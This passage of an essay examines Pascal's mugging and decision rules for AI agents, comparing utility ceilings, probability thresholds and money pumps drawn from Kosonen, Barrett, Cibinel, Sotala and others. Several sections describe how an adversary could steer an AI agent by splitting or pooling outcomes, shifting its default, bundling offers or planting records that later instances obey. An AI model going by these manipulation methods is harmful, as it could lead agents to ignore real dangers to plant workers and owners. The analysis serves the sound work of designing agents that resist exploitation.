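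The designer is limiting the AI's willingness to gamble on behalf of other people, who may not share its ceiling. If its owner would also refuse the mugger, a well-chosen ceiling makes the AI act as the owner would. But if the owner wants to maximise the expected number of lives, the AI will turn down bets that the owner would take, including some that are very likely to succeed.

Letting the AI learn its owner's values instead can remove the ceiling. Suppose the AI is almost certain that its owner's utility follows the exponential formula with N at 10^10, but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that every life adds 1/N without limit. If it averages the two functions, weighted by their probabilities, the result has no ceiling, and a promise of slightly more than 10^18 lives will persuade it to give the mugger $5. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the average as well, which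 means overruling any owner whose values turn out to be unbounded.

Defenders of a ceiling can reply that unbounded utility has worse consequences, such as trades in which a fanatic will pay any amount to get back a ticket it has just given up. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post, defends a bounded utility function by citing the problems that Pascal's wager causes for unbounded ones, though its author admits to having no fully satisfying argument. The comparison with fanaticism will not persuade people who find it absurd to refuse Likely Utopia, because they can reject fanaticism as well.

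A better reply to the small-world attack is to measure only what the agent changes. If lives on other planets do not enter its calculation, a stranger's claims about how many there are cannot alter the weight of his promise. This suits an AI with a limited job. Suppose a purchasing agent can save its company at most $1 million, and its utility depends only on the amount saved. At a credence of 10^-15, no promise could be worth more than a billionth of a dollar to it. An AI told to do as much good as possible has no natural limit, so its designer would have to choose one and accept that the AI will sometimes refuse a very good bet.

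## Thresholds on probability and how redescribing outcomes defeats them

A ceiling on utility limits how much the mugger can promise. Another approach is to build an agent that ignores his promise because he is so unlikely to keep it. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the first version of the St. Petersburg game, suggested valuing the game this way. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen quotes this remark and discusses two recent defenders of the idea. Bradley Monton (2019) argues that rational agents must ignore small enough probabilities, while Nicholas Smith (2014) argues only that they may.

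Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. An agent that uses it takes these steps:

1. Set a threshold, t.
2. List the possible outcomes of each act with their probabilities.
3. Delete every outcome whose probability is below t.
4. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Proposals for t vary enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's figure is roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks each person may choose their own. Bostrom's Pascal would have kept his wallet under any of these thresholds, because his credence in the mugger's offer was lower still,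 at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Suppose a designer sets the threshold t at 10^-6. In the St. Petersburg game, the agent then counts only the first 19 prizes and values the game at about $19, close to the $20 maximum that Hájek and Jackson think most people would pay. If the agent's credence in the mugger's promise is 10^-7, it will refuse however much he promises. But if its credence is 2 × 10^-6, a promise of 10^12 happy days is worth two million happy days to it. So the mugger needs to get the probability of his outcome over the threshold, and he may be able to do that without changing any of the agent's beliefs.

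### Splitting and pooling

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant where an old pump has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing next week and releasing poisonous gas. The agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in a million, so it takes this risk into account and plans to replace the pump. A manager who wants to save the money gives it a new list of outcomes, in which a failure in each minute of the week is a separate entry. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so each entry has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. The agent deletes them all and proceeds as if the pump could not fail.

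Redescribing outcomes can also raise a probability above the threshold. Suppose a stranger tells the agent twenty far-fetched stories about why paying him will lead to something wonderful. The agent gives each story a credence of 10^-7, which is below the threshold, and no two of them can both be true. The stranger then asks how likely it is that "something vast happens" if the agent pays. That probability is 2 × 10^-6, which is above the threshold, so the agent has to take the possibility into account and will pay if the promised reward is large enough.

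Neither the manager nor the stranger has lied about a probability, but whoever writes the list of outcomes can make the agent overlook a serious danger or pursue a fantasy.

Splitting is the more powerful of these tricks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that it can hide a risk of any size, because one can always divide the risk into enough pieces to bring each below the threshold. Pooling works only if the combined probability reaches the threshold. If the agent gave each story a credence of 10^-16, as Bostrom's Pascal did, the stranger would need to pool ten billion of them.

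People can also make such divisions without meaning to deceive anyone. A *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the value of the far future contrasts extinction from an asteroid on 4 January 2055, which is specific enough to fall below the threshold, with extinction from a pandemic this century, which is broad enough to pass it. Kosonen's thesis gives an example that divides the outcome by victim. Someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person, but likely to hit somebody.

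A natural repair is to treat two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. All 10,000 pump failures would then count as one outcome, provided they were equally bad. Barrington gives a counterexample. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. If it went astray, Boris's missile would kill 100 civilians. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with equal chances, and kill either 99 or 101. With a threshold of 0.3 percent, Boris has to consider the risk, but Doris can ignore it because each of her bad outcomes has a probability of only 0.2 percent.

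The manager of the chemical plant could do the same by having the plant pay a slightly different fine depending on the minute in which the pump fails. No two failures would then be equally bad, so the agent would again ignore them all.

Kosonen adds the case of a dart that is equally likely to hit any point on a board, where each point gives a different prize. The probability of hitting any one point is zero, so the agent would delete every outcome however low the threshold was. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests combining neighbouring points into regions before applying the threshold. This handles the dartboard, but someone still has to decide how large the regions should be.

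### From outcomes to states

Naive discounting has another fault, even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Suppose the agent is offered a free ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $1 million. If that probability is below its threshold, the agent ignores the prize and is indifferent between taking the ticket and leaving it. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and might turn out better.

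Kosonen's next rule, lexical discounting, uses the deleted outcomes to break ties, so the agent takes the free ticket. But it fails when the options are not quite tied. Set the threshold at 3 percent and compare these two gambles:

| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A, and in the second column it pays $90 more. The agent deletes the $100 prize from both gambles, because A offers it with a probability of 0.01 and B with a probability of 0.02. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their totals:

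- A: (0.50 / 0.99) × 10 ≈ $5.05
- B: (0.49 / 0.98) × 10 = $5.00

It chooses A. Improving the prize in the second column made that prize improbable enough to ignore, so B lost a chance of $10 and gained nothing.

The agent can avoid this mistake by ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. It then leaves out the middle two columns for both gambles, finds a tie, and picks B because it has the higher expected value when every column counts. But the agent also has to decide what counts as a single state. One method is to compare the options two at a time and to merge any states between which neither option's result differs. Kosonen tests this with a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2 percent:

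| Number drawn | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

- A against B: numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 2 percent, so the agent counts it. A is worth $20 and B $10, so it prefers A.
- B against C: number 1 is a state by itself with a probability of 1 percent, so the agent ignores it. It prefers B's $10 to C's $1.
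- C against A: numbers 1 and 2 are now separate states, and the agent ignores both. It prefers C's $1 to A's nothing.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it instead compares all three options at once, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states throughout, and it chooses B. Without C, it would choose A. Anyone who wants the agent to choose B can therefore add C as an option, knowing the agent won't choose C. This is another way to steer the agent without changing a probability or a prize.

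Kosonen also considers comparing each option separately with the status quo, ignoring the other options. In the earlier example with the $100 prizes, the agent then merges the two middle columns when it evaluates B but not when it evaluates A. It gets the same figures of $5.05 and $5.00, and again chooses the gamble that is never better.

### Cutting off the tails

Kosonen's more successful rules use cumulative probabilities: the agent considers how likely it is to gain at least a given amount, rather than how likely it is to get a particular prize. In stochastic discounting, the agent starts with the smallest gain and multiplies it by the chance of gaining at least that much. It then adds each further increase, multiplied by the chance of gaining at least the larger amount, and stops when that chance falls below the threshold. It treats losses in the same way.

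In the example with the $100 prizes, both gambles have a 51 percent chance of paying at least $10, so both are worth 0.51 × $10 = $5.10. The chance of $100 is too small to count in either, so the agent uses it only to break the tie and chooses B.

The size of a gain or loss depends on where one starts measuring. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent, and an agent must choose between $1 for certain and a gamble with a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 99 percent chance of winning $10. An agent with no money ignores the loss and takes the gamble. An agent that has $2,000 and measures its final wealth refuses the gamble, because it is certain to end up with at least $1,000 even if it loses, so the threshold does not exclude the loss. If the same agent measures changes from its current wealth, it ignores the loss and takes the gamble.

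Tail discounting does not need a zero point. Beckstead and Thomas describe it as a "cleaned-up" version of the view that Smith and Monton defend. Kosonen's exact rule is as follows:

1. Arrange the possible outcomes of an act from worst to best.
2. Remove a total probability of t from the bottom of the list and t from the top. If a cut falls within an outcome, remove only part of that outcome's probability.
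3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the expected utility.
5. If two acts tie, choose the one with the higher expected utility before any cuts.

Let Q(r) be the utility of the outcome at position r, where r runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The value of the act is then

V = (1 / (1 − 2t)) × ∫ Q(r) dr, from r = t to r = 1 − t

Statisticians call this a trimmed mean. With the threshold at 3 percent, both gambles with $100 prizes are worth (0.48 / 0.94) × 10, or about $5.11, and the tie-break again favours B.

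Tail discounting defeats the manager's trick with the pump. If the 10,000 failures are the worst possible outcomes, they sit together at the bottom of the list, with a total probability of 10^-3. The agent cuts off 10^-6 and keeps 99.9 percent of the risk, however finely the manager divides it. The stranger's twenty stories sit together at the top, with a total probability of 2 × 10^-6, so half of it survives the cut however he groups them. The agent may still pay him, but only because it gives that much credence to something vast happening.

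Under stochastic or tail discounting, an agent may ignore the worst outcome of a dangerous gamble once that gamble is part of a larger one, because the outcome is then less probable. This violates the Independence axiom and leaves the agent open to a losing sequence of trades.

### Vast value that may exist anyway

Tail discounting leads the agent to choose the charity in Long-Shot Utopia, where the alternative is research with a 10^-18 chance of creating 10^27 lives. Barrett shows that a small addition to the story reverses this choice. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever the agent does. The numbers of lives are then

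| Probability | 0.99 − 10^-18 | 10^-18 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^27 + 1,000 |
| Research | 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |

If the agent funds the research, its chance of ending up in a world with 10^27 lives is 0.01 + 10^-18. When it removes 10^-6 from the top of the list, nearly all of the 0.01 remains, so the extra 10^-18 still counts. It adds 10^-18 × 10^27, or a billion, expected lives, so the agent prefers the research to saving a thousand people.

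The baseline also determines how large a promise the mugger can usefully make. Let v* be the highest value that the agent has at least a one-in-a-million chance of reaching no matter what it does. If the mugger offers an additional chance d of something better than v*, the agent counts it as a gain of about d × v*, because it cuts off everything above v*. So v* works like the ceiling on utility, except that it depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of a number its designer picked.

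A mugger can exploit this before he makes his offer by talking about humanity's prospects of settling other galaxies, without claiming any part in them. If the agent comes to think there is one chance in 100,000 of a future with 10^27 happy days, then a credence of 10^-16 in the mugger's own promise makes that promise worth up to 10^11 happy days. Religious belief can have the same effect. Kosonen notes that an agent with a non-negligible credence in going to heaven would rarely discount anything.

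Barrett responds by applying tail discounting to the difference an act makes. In each state of the world, the agent subtracts the value of what would have happened anyway from the value of what will happen if it acts. The research makes a difference of 10^27 lives with a probability of 10^-18 and otherwise makes none, so the agent values it at zero and chooses the charity. Events in distant galaxies that the agent can't affect no longer influence its decision.

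Barrett admits that this rule violates stochastic dominance. In the earlier ancient Egypt example, the gamble dominated the sure thing once the background was included. But with a threshold above 1 in 5, an agent that looked only at differences would ignore the gamble's 1,000 lives and choose the sure thing. Barrett is inclined to accept this, because otherwise the ancient Egyptians would affect the decision, but does not claim that the choice is easy.

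The agent also has to know what would have happened anyway. Barrett gives an example with three options:

| Chance | Cold | Medium | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $1,000,100 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $100 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $50 | $100 |

With a threshold of 6 percent, an agent that will get Cold by default prefers Medium, because it counts the $50 gain and ignores the 5 percent chance of losing nearly $1 million. If Medium is the default, it prefers Hot for the same reason. But if Hot is the default, it prefers Cold, because Cold raises its chance of getting the million by 10 percentage points, which is above the threshold.

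An agent with Cold as its default would refuse to swap it directly for Hot. Someone who wants the agent to accept Hot can first persuade it that it will get Medium if it does nothing. When an AI agent is in the middle of a task, what "doing nothing" means may be quite unclear. If it has begun a bank transfer, the default could be to complete the transfer or to cancel it.

A stranger can use this to split a danger again. If the threshold is 10^-6, he could get the agent to accept an additional 9 × 10^-7 risk of disaster, treat the result as the new default, and repeat. After about 1,100 rounds, the agent would have accepted a risk of about 1 in 1,000. This is useful to someone who wants the agent to do something dangerous, but less useful to a mugger who promises a vast reward, because the agent ignores a 10^-16 chance of a reward whichever option is the default.

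### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that these failures are part of a general problem with probability discounting, also called Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet it would be a mistake to ignore any of them. Anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore needs a procedure that tells these lotteries apart from the mugger's offer. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure leads either to fanatical choices as bad as those of an agent that simply maximises expected utility, or to circular preferences.

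Barrett credits Cibinel with versions of both problems described above. An agent that applies tail discounting to final outcomes makes the fanatical choice of the research as soon as there is a 1 percent chance of a vast future even without it. An agent that applies it to differences switches from Cold to Medium to Hot and back to Cold. Cibinel argues that changing the threshold to suit the context doesn't help, because one of the two problems always returns.

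Fixing the default for good, for instance as the way the world was heading when the owner switched the agent on, prevents circular preferences but leads to fanaticism, as Cibinel's argument implies. The preferences can't form a circle because each option has a single value. But suppose that a year later some discovery creates a 1 percent chance of 10^27 additional lives. Measured from the old default, those lives are part of the difference between the worlds the agent now has to compare, so the agent again counts a further 10^-18 chance of them.

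The dilemma is a serious objection to discounting as a theory of rational choice. Its importance for an AI agent depends on which failure an attacker can exploit more easily. An attacker can exploit fanaticism with a single offer if the agent has some hope of a vast future. Exploiting the circle requires changing the agent's default several times, which gives the agent's owner more chances to notice.

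### A threshold based on a lifetime

All the thresholds so far come from somebody's sense of which risks are too small to matter. Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tries to derive one from the long-run argument for maximising expected utility. If a deal is so unlikely to pay off that you would not expect it to do so even once in your life, its expected utility is a poor guide to what you will get. Sotala proposes to ignore a probability P if

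(number of deals with probability P that you can make in your life) × P < 1

Suppose you could accept one offer a second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion offers, and each had a 10^-21 chance of paying off. The probability that none of them would ever do so is 0.999999999998. Sotala compares three strategies for an agent that has 1,000 units of time:

| Deal | Time per deal | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per deal | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Value of the strategy |
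|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10^14 | 10^(Graham's number) | 3 × 10^-12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C every time and ignores B's astronomical expected utility. The rule has a clear rationale, and it lets an agent with a long future take gambles with a lower chance of success than it allows an agent that may not survive the week.

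But Sotala admits that requiring one expected payoff is too strict, because people should wear seat belts even though most will never be in a crash where one saves them. Sotala suggests replacing the 1 with a smaller number that reflects the agent's caution, but has no objective way to choose it. One reader replied that this amounts to "defining away Pascal's Mugging by fiat". Another invented an "Inverse Lottery" to exploit people who follow the rule. Of 10,000 ticket holders, all but one receive $1, and the other pays $20,000. Anyone who follows the rule and expects to be offered fewer than 10,000 such tickets in a lifetime ignores the possible loss and accepts a ticket, so the organiser makes $10,001 a round.

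The rule also creates a sudden jump. If you live for 80 years and a nearly infinite disaster happens on average every 80.01 years, you ignore it. If it happens every 79.99 years, preventing it dominates your decisions. One reader considered phasing in the threshold, but concluded that, with stakes this large, this would only move the jump, perhaps to disasters that occur every 8,000 years. Another reader thought uncertainty about your lifespan would smooth it out.

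Repartitioning is also a problem here. A reader imagined that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. The diet seems harmless when each disease is considered separately, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent. The reader thought it would be much more dangerous for an AI to make this mistake.

For an AI, it is also unclear what counts as a lifetime. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent, and each considers 1,000 deals a day for ten years. The threshold is about 3 × 10^-7 if the designer counts one copy's deals, and about 3 × 10^-13 if the designer counts all the copies' deals. Sotala raises the same question about people, asking whether the rule should cover an individual or the whole species.

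### What a fixed partition can do

The agent could divide all possible outcomes into its own categories before it hears from the mugger, and keep to them however he describes its options. Suppose it has 60 categories, each covering a tenfold range of gains or losses in lives. The minute-by-minute list of pump failures then has no effect, because the failures all do similar damage and so fall into one category. Someone could still arrange for a danger to spread across categories, but if the agent ignores every category with a probability below 10^-6, it can overlook a total probability of no more than 60 × 10^-6, or about 1 in 17,000.

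The threshold has to be fixed as well. Barrington argues that lowering it as the number of categories grows does not solve the partition problem. It would also let the mugger lower the threshold by adding categories. If the threshold were 1 percent divided by the number of categories, he could divide the ordinary outcomes into a million harmless varieties. The threshold would then fall to 10^-8, and his story, with a probability of 10^-7, would count.

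The categories should also be based on the difference the agent makes. If they are based on final outcomes, the mugger's reward goes into the same category as any vast future that might happen anyway, so the agent can't ignore it. With a fixed threshold and fixed categories for differences, the agent will turn down a single offer from a mugger whose claims it finds as incredible as Pascal did. The mugger now has to raise the agent's credence from 10^-16 to 10^-6, which he can't do by redescribing the same possibilities.

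This protection depends on the agent's credences. If the agent never gives a claim a probability below one in a million, perhaps because it has no good way to tell such small probabilities apart, a threshold of 10^-6 will not exclude anything. Two proposals avoid relying only on how small a probability is. The first, in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds in a lottery, from low credences that express the agent's own uncertainty. An agent that rounded down only the low credences could ignore the Seventh Dimension and still count every pump failure, because maintenance records show how often pumps fail. But it might also ignore a new kind of danger that nobody has records of yet.

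*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith who defended discounting in 2014), defends a "normic" threshold, which depends on how abnormal a possibility would be rather than how probable it is. Splitting an outcome should not make the parts more abnormal, since a pump failure at 3:07 on Tuesday is no more abnormal than a pump failure. But the designer would need a way to measure abnormality, which is harder to program than a probability.

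Even a threshold that nobody can manipulate leaves the agent indifferent to some real dangers. Barrington objects that an agent that ignores a possibility also ignores how bad it would be. Suppose the plant has a one-in-two-million chance of an accident that would kill a billion people. The expected number of deaths is 500, but an agent with a threshold of 10^-6 would spend nothing to prevent the accident.

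## Repeated offers and money pumps against agents that ignore small probabilities

The agent that runs the chemical plant makes many decisions. Suppose that every time it opens a certain valve, there is a 1-in-10-million chance of a fatal explosion. With a threshold of one in a million, it ignores the danger each time. If it opens the valve ten million times, the chance of at least one explosion is

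1 − (1 − 10^-7)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The agent never faces a single decision in which the risk is large enough to count.

### Acts, plans and copies

Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, warned that the level of risk actually ignored under a policy of exempting trivial risks may be very different from the level the policy specifies.

The obvious fix is for the agent to compare its threshold with the risk of the whole series. Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith give this answer to an objection from Yoaav Isaacs, arguing that one should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seat belts the same way, as a way to reduce your overall risk rather than the risk of any one journey.

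The agent then has to know which series its act belongs to. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of the agent, one in each of its plants, and each copy opens its valve 1,000 times a day.

| What the agent compares with the threshold | Openings | Chance of an explosion | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opening | 1 | 1 in 10 million | No |
| A task with five openings | 5 | 5 in 10 million | No |
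| One copy's day | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| All the copies' day | 10 million | 63 percent | Yes |

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, argue that a threshold must apply either locally or globally, and that both options raise problems. Lundgren and Stefánsson, in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a rule with such a threshold either ignores risks that nobody should ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or is unusable for agents with limited time and information. The company's agent would have the second problem if it used the last row of the table, because each copy would need to know what the other 9,999 were doing. Even with that information, a copy that counts only the difference its own act makes would ignore the risk of one more opening, which adds less than 10^-7 to the company's total risk, unless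 the designer made it choose as if it were choosing for every copy.

Applying the threshold to a whole series of acts also weakens the defence against muggers. A threshold of 10^-6 for a series of ten million acts is equivalent to about 10^-13 for each act. For ten billion acts it is about 10^-16 each, which is the chance Bostrom's Pascal gave of the mugger keeping his promise. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when we think about larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to maximise expected value every time. If our preference about the series should guide each single choice, a threshold would make little difference.

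Anyone who wants something from the agent can choose whether to split or bundle their offers. A saboteur would ask for one valve opening at a time, while someone selling long shots would do better to bundle them. Suppose a stranger sells $1 lottery tickets, each with an independent 10^-7 chance of winning $1 billion, and the agent believes these odds. The agent applies tail discounting, with a threshold of 10^-6, to the difference each deal makes to what it already has.

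1. The stranger offers one ticket. The agent ignores the prize and refuses.
2. He offers a bundle of 20 tickets for $20. The chance of a prize is now 2 × 10^-6, and half of it survives the cut, so the agent values the bundle at about $1,000 and buys it.
3. He offers to buy the tickets back, one at a time, for a cent each. Each sale gives up only a 10^-7 chance of winning, which the agent ignores, so it sells all 20.

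The agent has no tickets left and is $19.80 poorer. An agent that looked ahead would have foreseen the sales and refused the bundle. Bostrom's mugger could not bundle his promises this way, because they all depend on the same unlikely powers.

### Paying to keep what it already has

Kosonen describes a money pump that works on agents that do look ahead. It exploits the way discounting violates the Independence axiom: mixing the same third prospect into two others can push a danger below the threshold, and so reverse the agent's preference between them. Her example uses three prospects:

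- A: nothing, for certain.
- B: a coin toss that either pays $1 or costs $1,000,000.
- C: $1, for certain.

A tail discounter with a threshold of 1 percent prefers A, which pays nothing, to B, which has an equal chance of paying $1 or costing $1,000,000. Its preference reverses when A and B are each given a 2 percent chance in a mixture, with a 98 percent chance of C, which pays $1. The mixture with A pays $1 with a probability of 98 percent and otherwise nothing. The mixture with B pays $1 with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise costs $1,000,000. The agent ignores the worst 1 percent of each mixture, which removes the million-dollar loss entirely, so it prefers the mixture with B and would do so however large the loss was.

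The exploiter uses this reversal as follows:

1. The agent starts with the mixture of B and C. The exploiter tells it about both of the offers he is going to make.
2. First offer: for half a cent, the agent can keep the mixture exactly as it is, and he will not trouble it again.
3. Second offer: if the agent refuses to pay and the 2 percent event happens, so that it faces the coin toss, he will let it swap the toss for nothing.

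| Plan | 98% | 1% | 1% | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| Pay at the first offer | $0.995 | $0.995 | −$1,000,000.005 | $0.995 |
| Refuse the first, accept the second | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0.99 |

The agent likes the first plan best but knows that it would not carry it out, because it would accept the swap if it had to face the coin toss. Refusing to pay therefore leads to the third plan, which it values slightly less than the second. So it pays half a cent at the first offer and, whatever happens, ends up half a cent worse off than if it had turned down both offers.

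A lower threshold does not keep the fee small. Suppose the plant's agent, with its threshold of one in a million, has signed a contract with a customer who has a 40 percent chance of placing an order. Filling the order would earn $1,000 but carry a 2-in-a-million risk of an accident costing $10 billion. The agent may cancel free of charge once the order arrives. Today, the chance of an accident is 0.4 × 2 × 10^-6, or 8 × 10^-7, so the agent ignores it and values the contract without the cancellation clause at $400. But if the order arrives, the risk will exceed the threshold, and the agent will cancel and earn nothing. The agent will therefore accept an offer from the other party to remove the clause for $300.

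The contract itself does more damage than the $300. Once the agent can no longer cancel, the contract has an expected value of 0.4 × ($1,000 − $20,000), or −$7,600, if every probability is counted. Kosonen considers this sort of choice irrational even if nobody charges for it, because the agent commits itself to a gamble that it would reject if it had to take it today.

### A jump at the threshold

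The Continuity Money Pump exploits the agent's probability threshold. Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 10^-6 and counts the rest in full. It values a ticket with exactly a 10^-6 chance of $1 billion at $1,000. If it holds a ticket for the same prize whose chance is lower by one part in ten million, it values that ticket at nothing. An exploiter can charge it $900 to swap its ticket for the first one, although the extra probability adds only a hundredth of a cent in expected value.

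Kosonen finds this pump less worrying than the other because the agent at least gets something for its money. Shrinking probabilities just above the threshold could also lower the price, though a bigger prize may raise it again. Tail discounting avoids the sudden jump because it cuts the same amount of probability from every gamble, so a prize whose probability is just above the threshold adds very little.

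### Looking one step ahead, or none

Foresight led the agent to pay in the Independence Money Pump, so one possible fix is to remove that foresight. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. It refuses to pay half a cent for what it already has, and accepts the swap later if the toss comes up. A software agent can easily work this way, since it doesn't need to remember earlier steps or forecast later ones.

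Kosonen defeats this agent by reversing the order. The exploiter first gives the agent the mixture of A and C, which cannot lose money, then charges it half a cent to swap that for the mixture of B and C. If the 2 percent event happens, the agent faces the coin toss, which it values at about −$500,000. It would pay $400,000 to get out of the toss, leaving it with what the original mixture would have given it, minus both payments.

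A myopic agent can also walk into a long shot by stages. Kosonen's example, Discounter's Ruin, assumes a threshold just below 1 percent:

- The first gamble has a 1 percent chance of paying $10 and otherwise costs a cent.
- If the agent wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 1 percent chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise.
- If it wins again, it can exchange the $10,000 for a 1 percent chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise.

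The agent accepts each gamble because 1 percent is above its threshold. But together the gambles give it a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which it would have ignored if offered it directly. Eight such stages would bring the chance down to 10^-16. A mugger could use the same method if he could make each stage of his story credible enough, given that the earlier stages had come true.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

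A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it unless something unexpected happens. In the Independence Money Pump, it plans to refuse both offers, so it pays nothing. But in 2 percent of cases it reaches the coin toss, where it must refuse a free way out of a gamble with a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 50 percent chance of gaining $1. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this, even for someone who is generally right to keep to plans.

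In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks how resolution is supposed to work. If the agent keeps to the plan while preferring to abandon it, it acts against its own preferences at the moment of choice. If it changes its preferences to favour the plan, it concedes that the original ones needed changing. If it values consistency for its own sake, it is hard to see why, since its reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply.

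Gustafsson also rejects the idea that adopting a plan removes the ability to break it. That seems right about people, but a designer could let a program revoke its own permission to accept a later trade. This would still face Gustafsson's further objection that binding yourself is an extra option, which the original problem did not include and which may have a price. In Kosonen's pump, an agent that pays half a cent is paying for that option.

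Software agents face an added difficulty, because a different instance may receive the second offer. That instance has to find the plan, recognise it as genuine and follow it, even though it calculates that the swap is better. If the first instance left no record, or the company has since changed the agent's goals, the second instance will probably accept. The first instance must also be confident that its successor will keep to the plan. If it expects the successor to accept the swap, it will pay the half cent, even if the successor would in fact have refused. And a record that later instances obey without question would be useful to an attacker who managed to write to it.

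### Avoiding plans it would not have chosen

Self-regulation, which Kosonen adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, relies on foresight instead of commitment. The agent lists every plan available at the start and identifies which it would choose if it could commit to one. It then avoids, if possible, any step after which its own preferences could lead it to a plan it would not have chosen. This fails in the money pump because both first steps lead to such plans, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between those steps.

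A more modest version forbids only steps that lead the agent to pay more for a plan it could get for less. This rules out paying the half cent, so the agent refuses the first offer and, if it reaches the coin toss, accepts the swap. Kosonen objects that this is arbitrary, because the agent ends up with a plan it values at $0.99 after rejecting one it values at $0.995. A designer need not mind, because the $0.99 plan never loses a million dollars and an owner who counted every probability would choose it too.

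This version also suits software better than resolution does, because each later instance can do what it prefers instead of following an earlier one's plan. But the first instance still has to know what offers are coming and predict how its successors will respond. The exploiter can also easily get around the rule by changing the contract he sells so that the event has a probability of 1.99 percent instead of 2 percent. The agent then pays for a plan almost identical to one it could have had free, and the rule does not apply because the two plans are not the same.

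### What an exploiter can take

Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments as tests of whether preferences are rational, rather than as practical methods of fraud. Fraud would be difficult in practice because the exploiter has to make sure the agent starts with the right contract, convince it that the second offer will come, and know its threshold fairly well. The $300 trick with the cancellation clause works only if the threshold is roughly between 0.8 and 2 in a million. If the exploiter made the order less likely, the trick would cover a wider range of thresholds, but the contract would be worth less. With a 4 percent chance of an order, the agent would pay no more than $40.

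Barrett describes a related trap that arises when an agent can wait for new information. The agent ignores chances of 5 percent or less and must choose between two boxes, Risky and Safe. There is a 10 percent chance that both are winners, in which case Risky is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or nothing, and Safe contains $1,000. Otherwise Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. Before the agent learns whether the boxes are winners, it ignores the 5 percent chance of the million and values Risky at $20 and Safe at $109. Once it learns, it prefers Risky either way. If it can wait for the news and then take either box for free, it foresees that it will take Risky, so it would rather pay up to $89 to take Safe now. An agent could make this mistake whenever it has to choose between acting now and waiting for a test result.

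Agents that maximise expected utility with no ceiling on their utility are no safer from exploitation through sequences of trades, as Barrett's example of a fanatic with St. Petersburg tickets shows. An agent whose utility has a ceiling avoids all of these money pumps if it maximises expected utility and looks ahead.

The plain mugging is much easier to carry out than any of these schemes, and it can cost an unbounded maximiser everything it owns. An agent with a threshold of one in a million refuses the mugger, though a carefully designed contract might still cost it a few hundred dollars in fees. In return, it accepts the danger that the small risks it ignores will add up, which can happen without anyone exploiting it. At 1,000 openings a day in each of 10,000 plants, the company's agents would cause an explosion about once a day on average, even if each risk they ignored was no greater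 than one in ten million.

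## How language models choose between gambles

The agents at the chemical plant follow a decision rule that their designer chose. Most AI agents that companies use today run on language models, which learn to produce text from examples, and nobody has written a decision rule into them. A model might behave like an agent with no ceiling on its utility, like one with a ceiling or a threshold, or like none of these. Researchers test this by offering the model gambles and recording what it picks. They usually compare its choices with those of an agent that maximises expected value, which is the average payoff in dollars or whatever else is at stake.

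### Certainty equivalents

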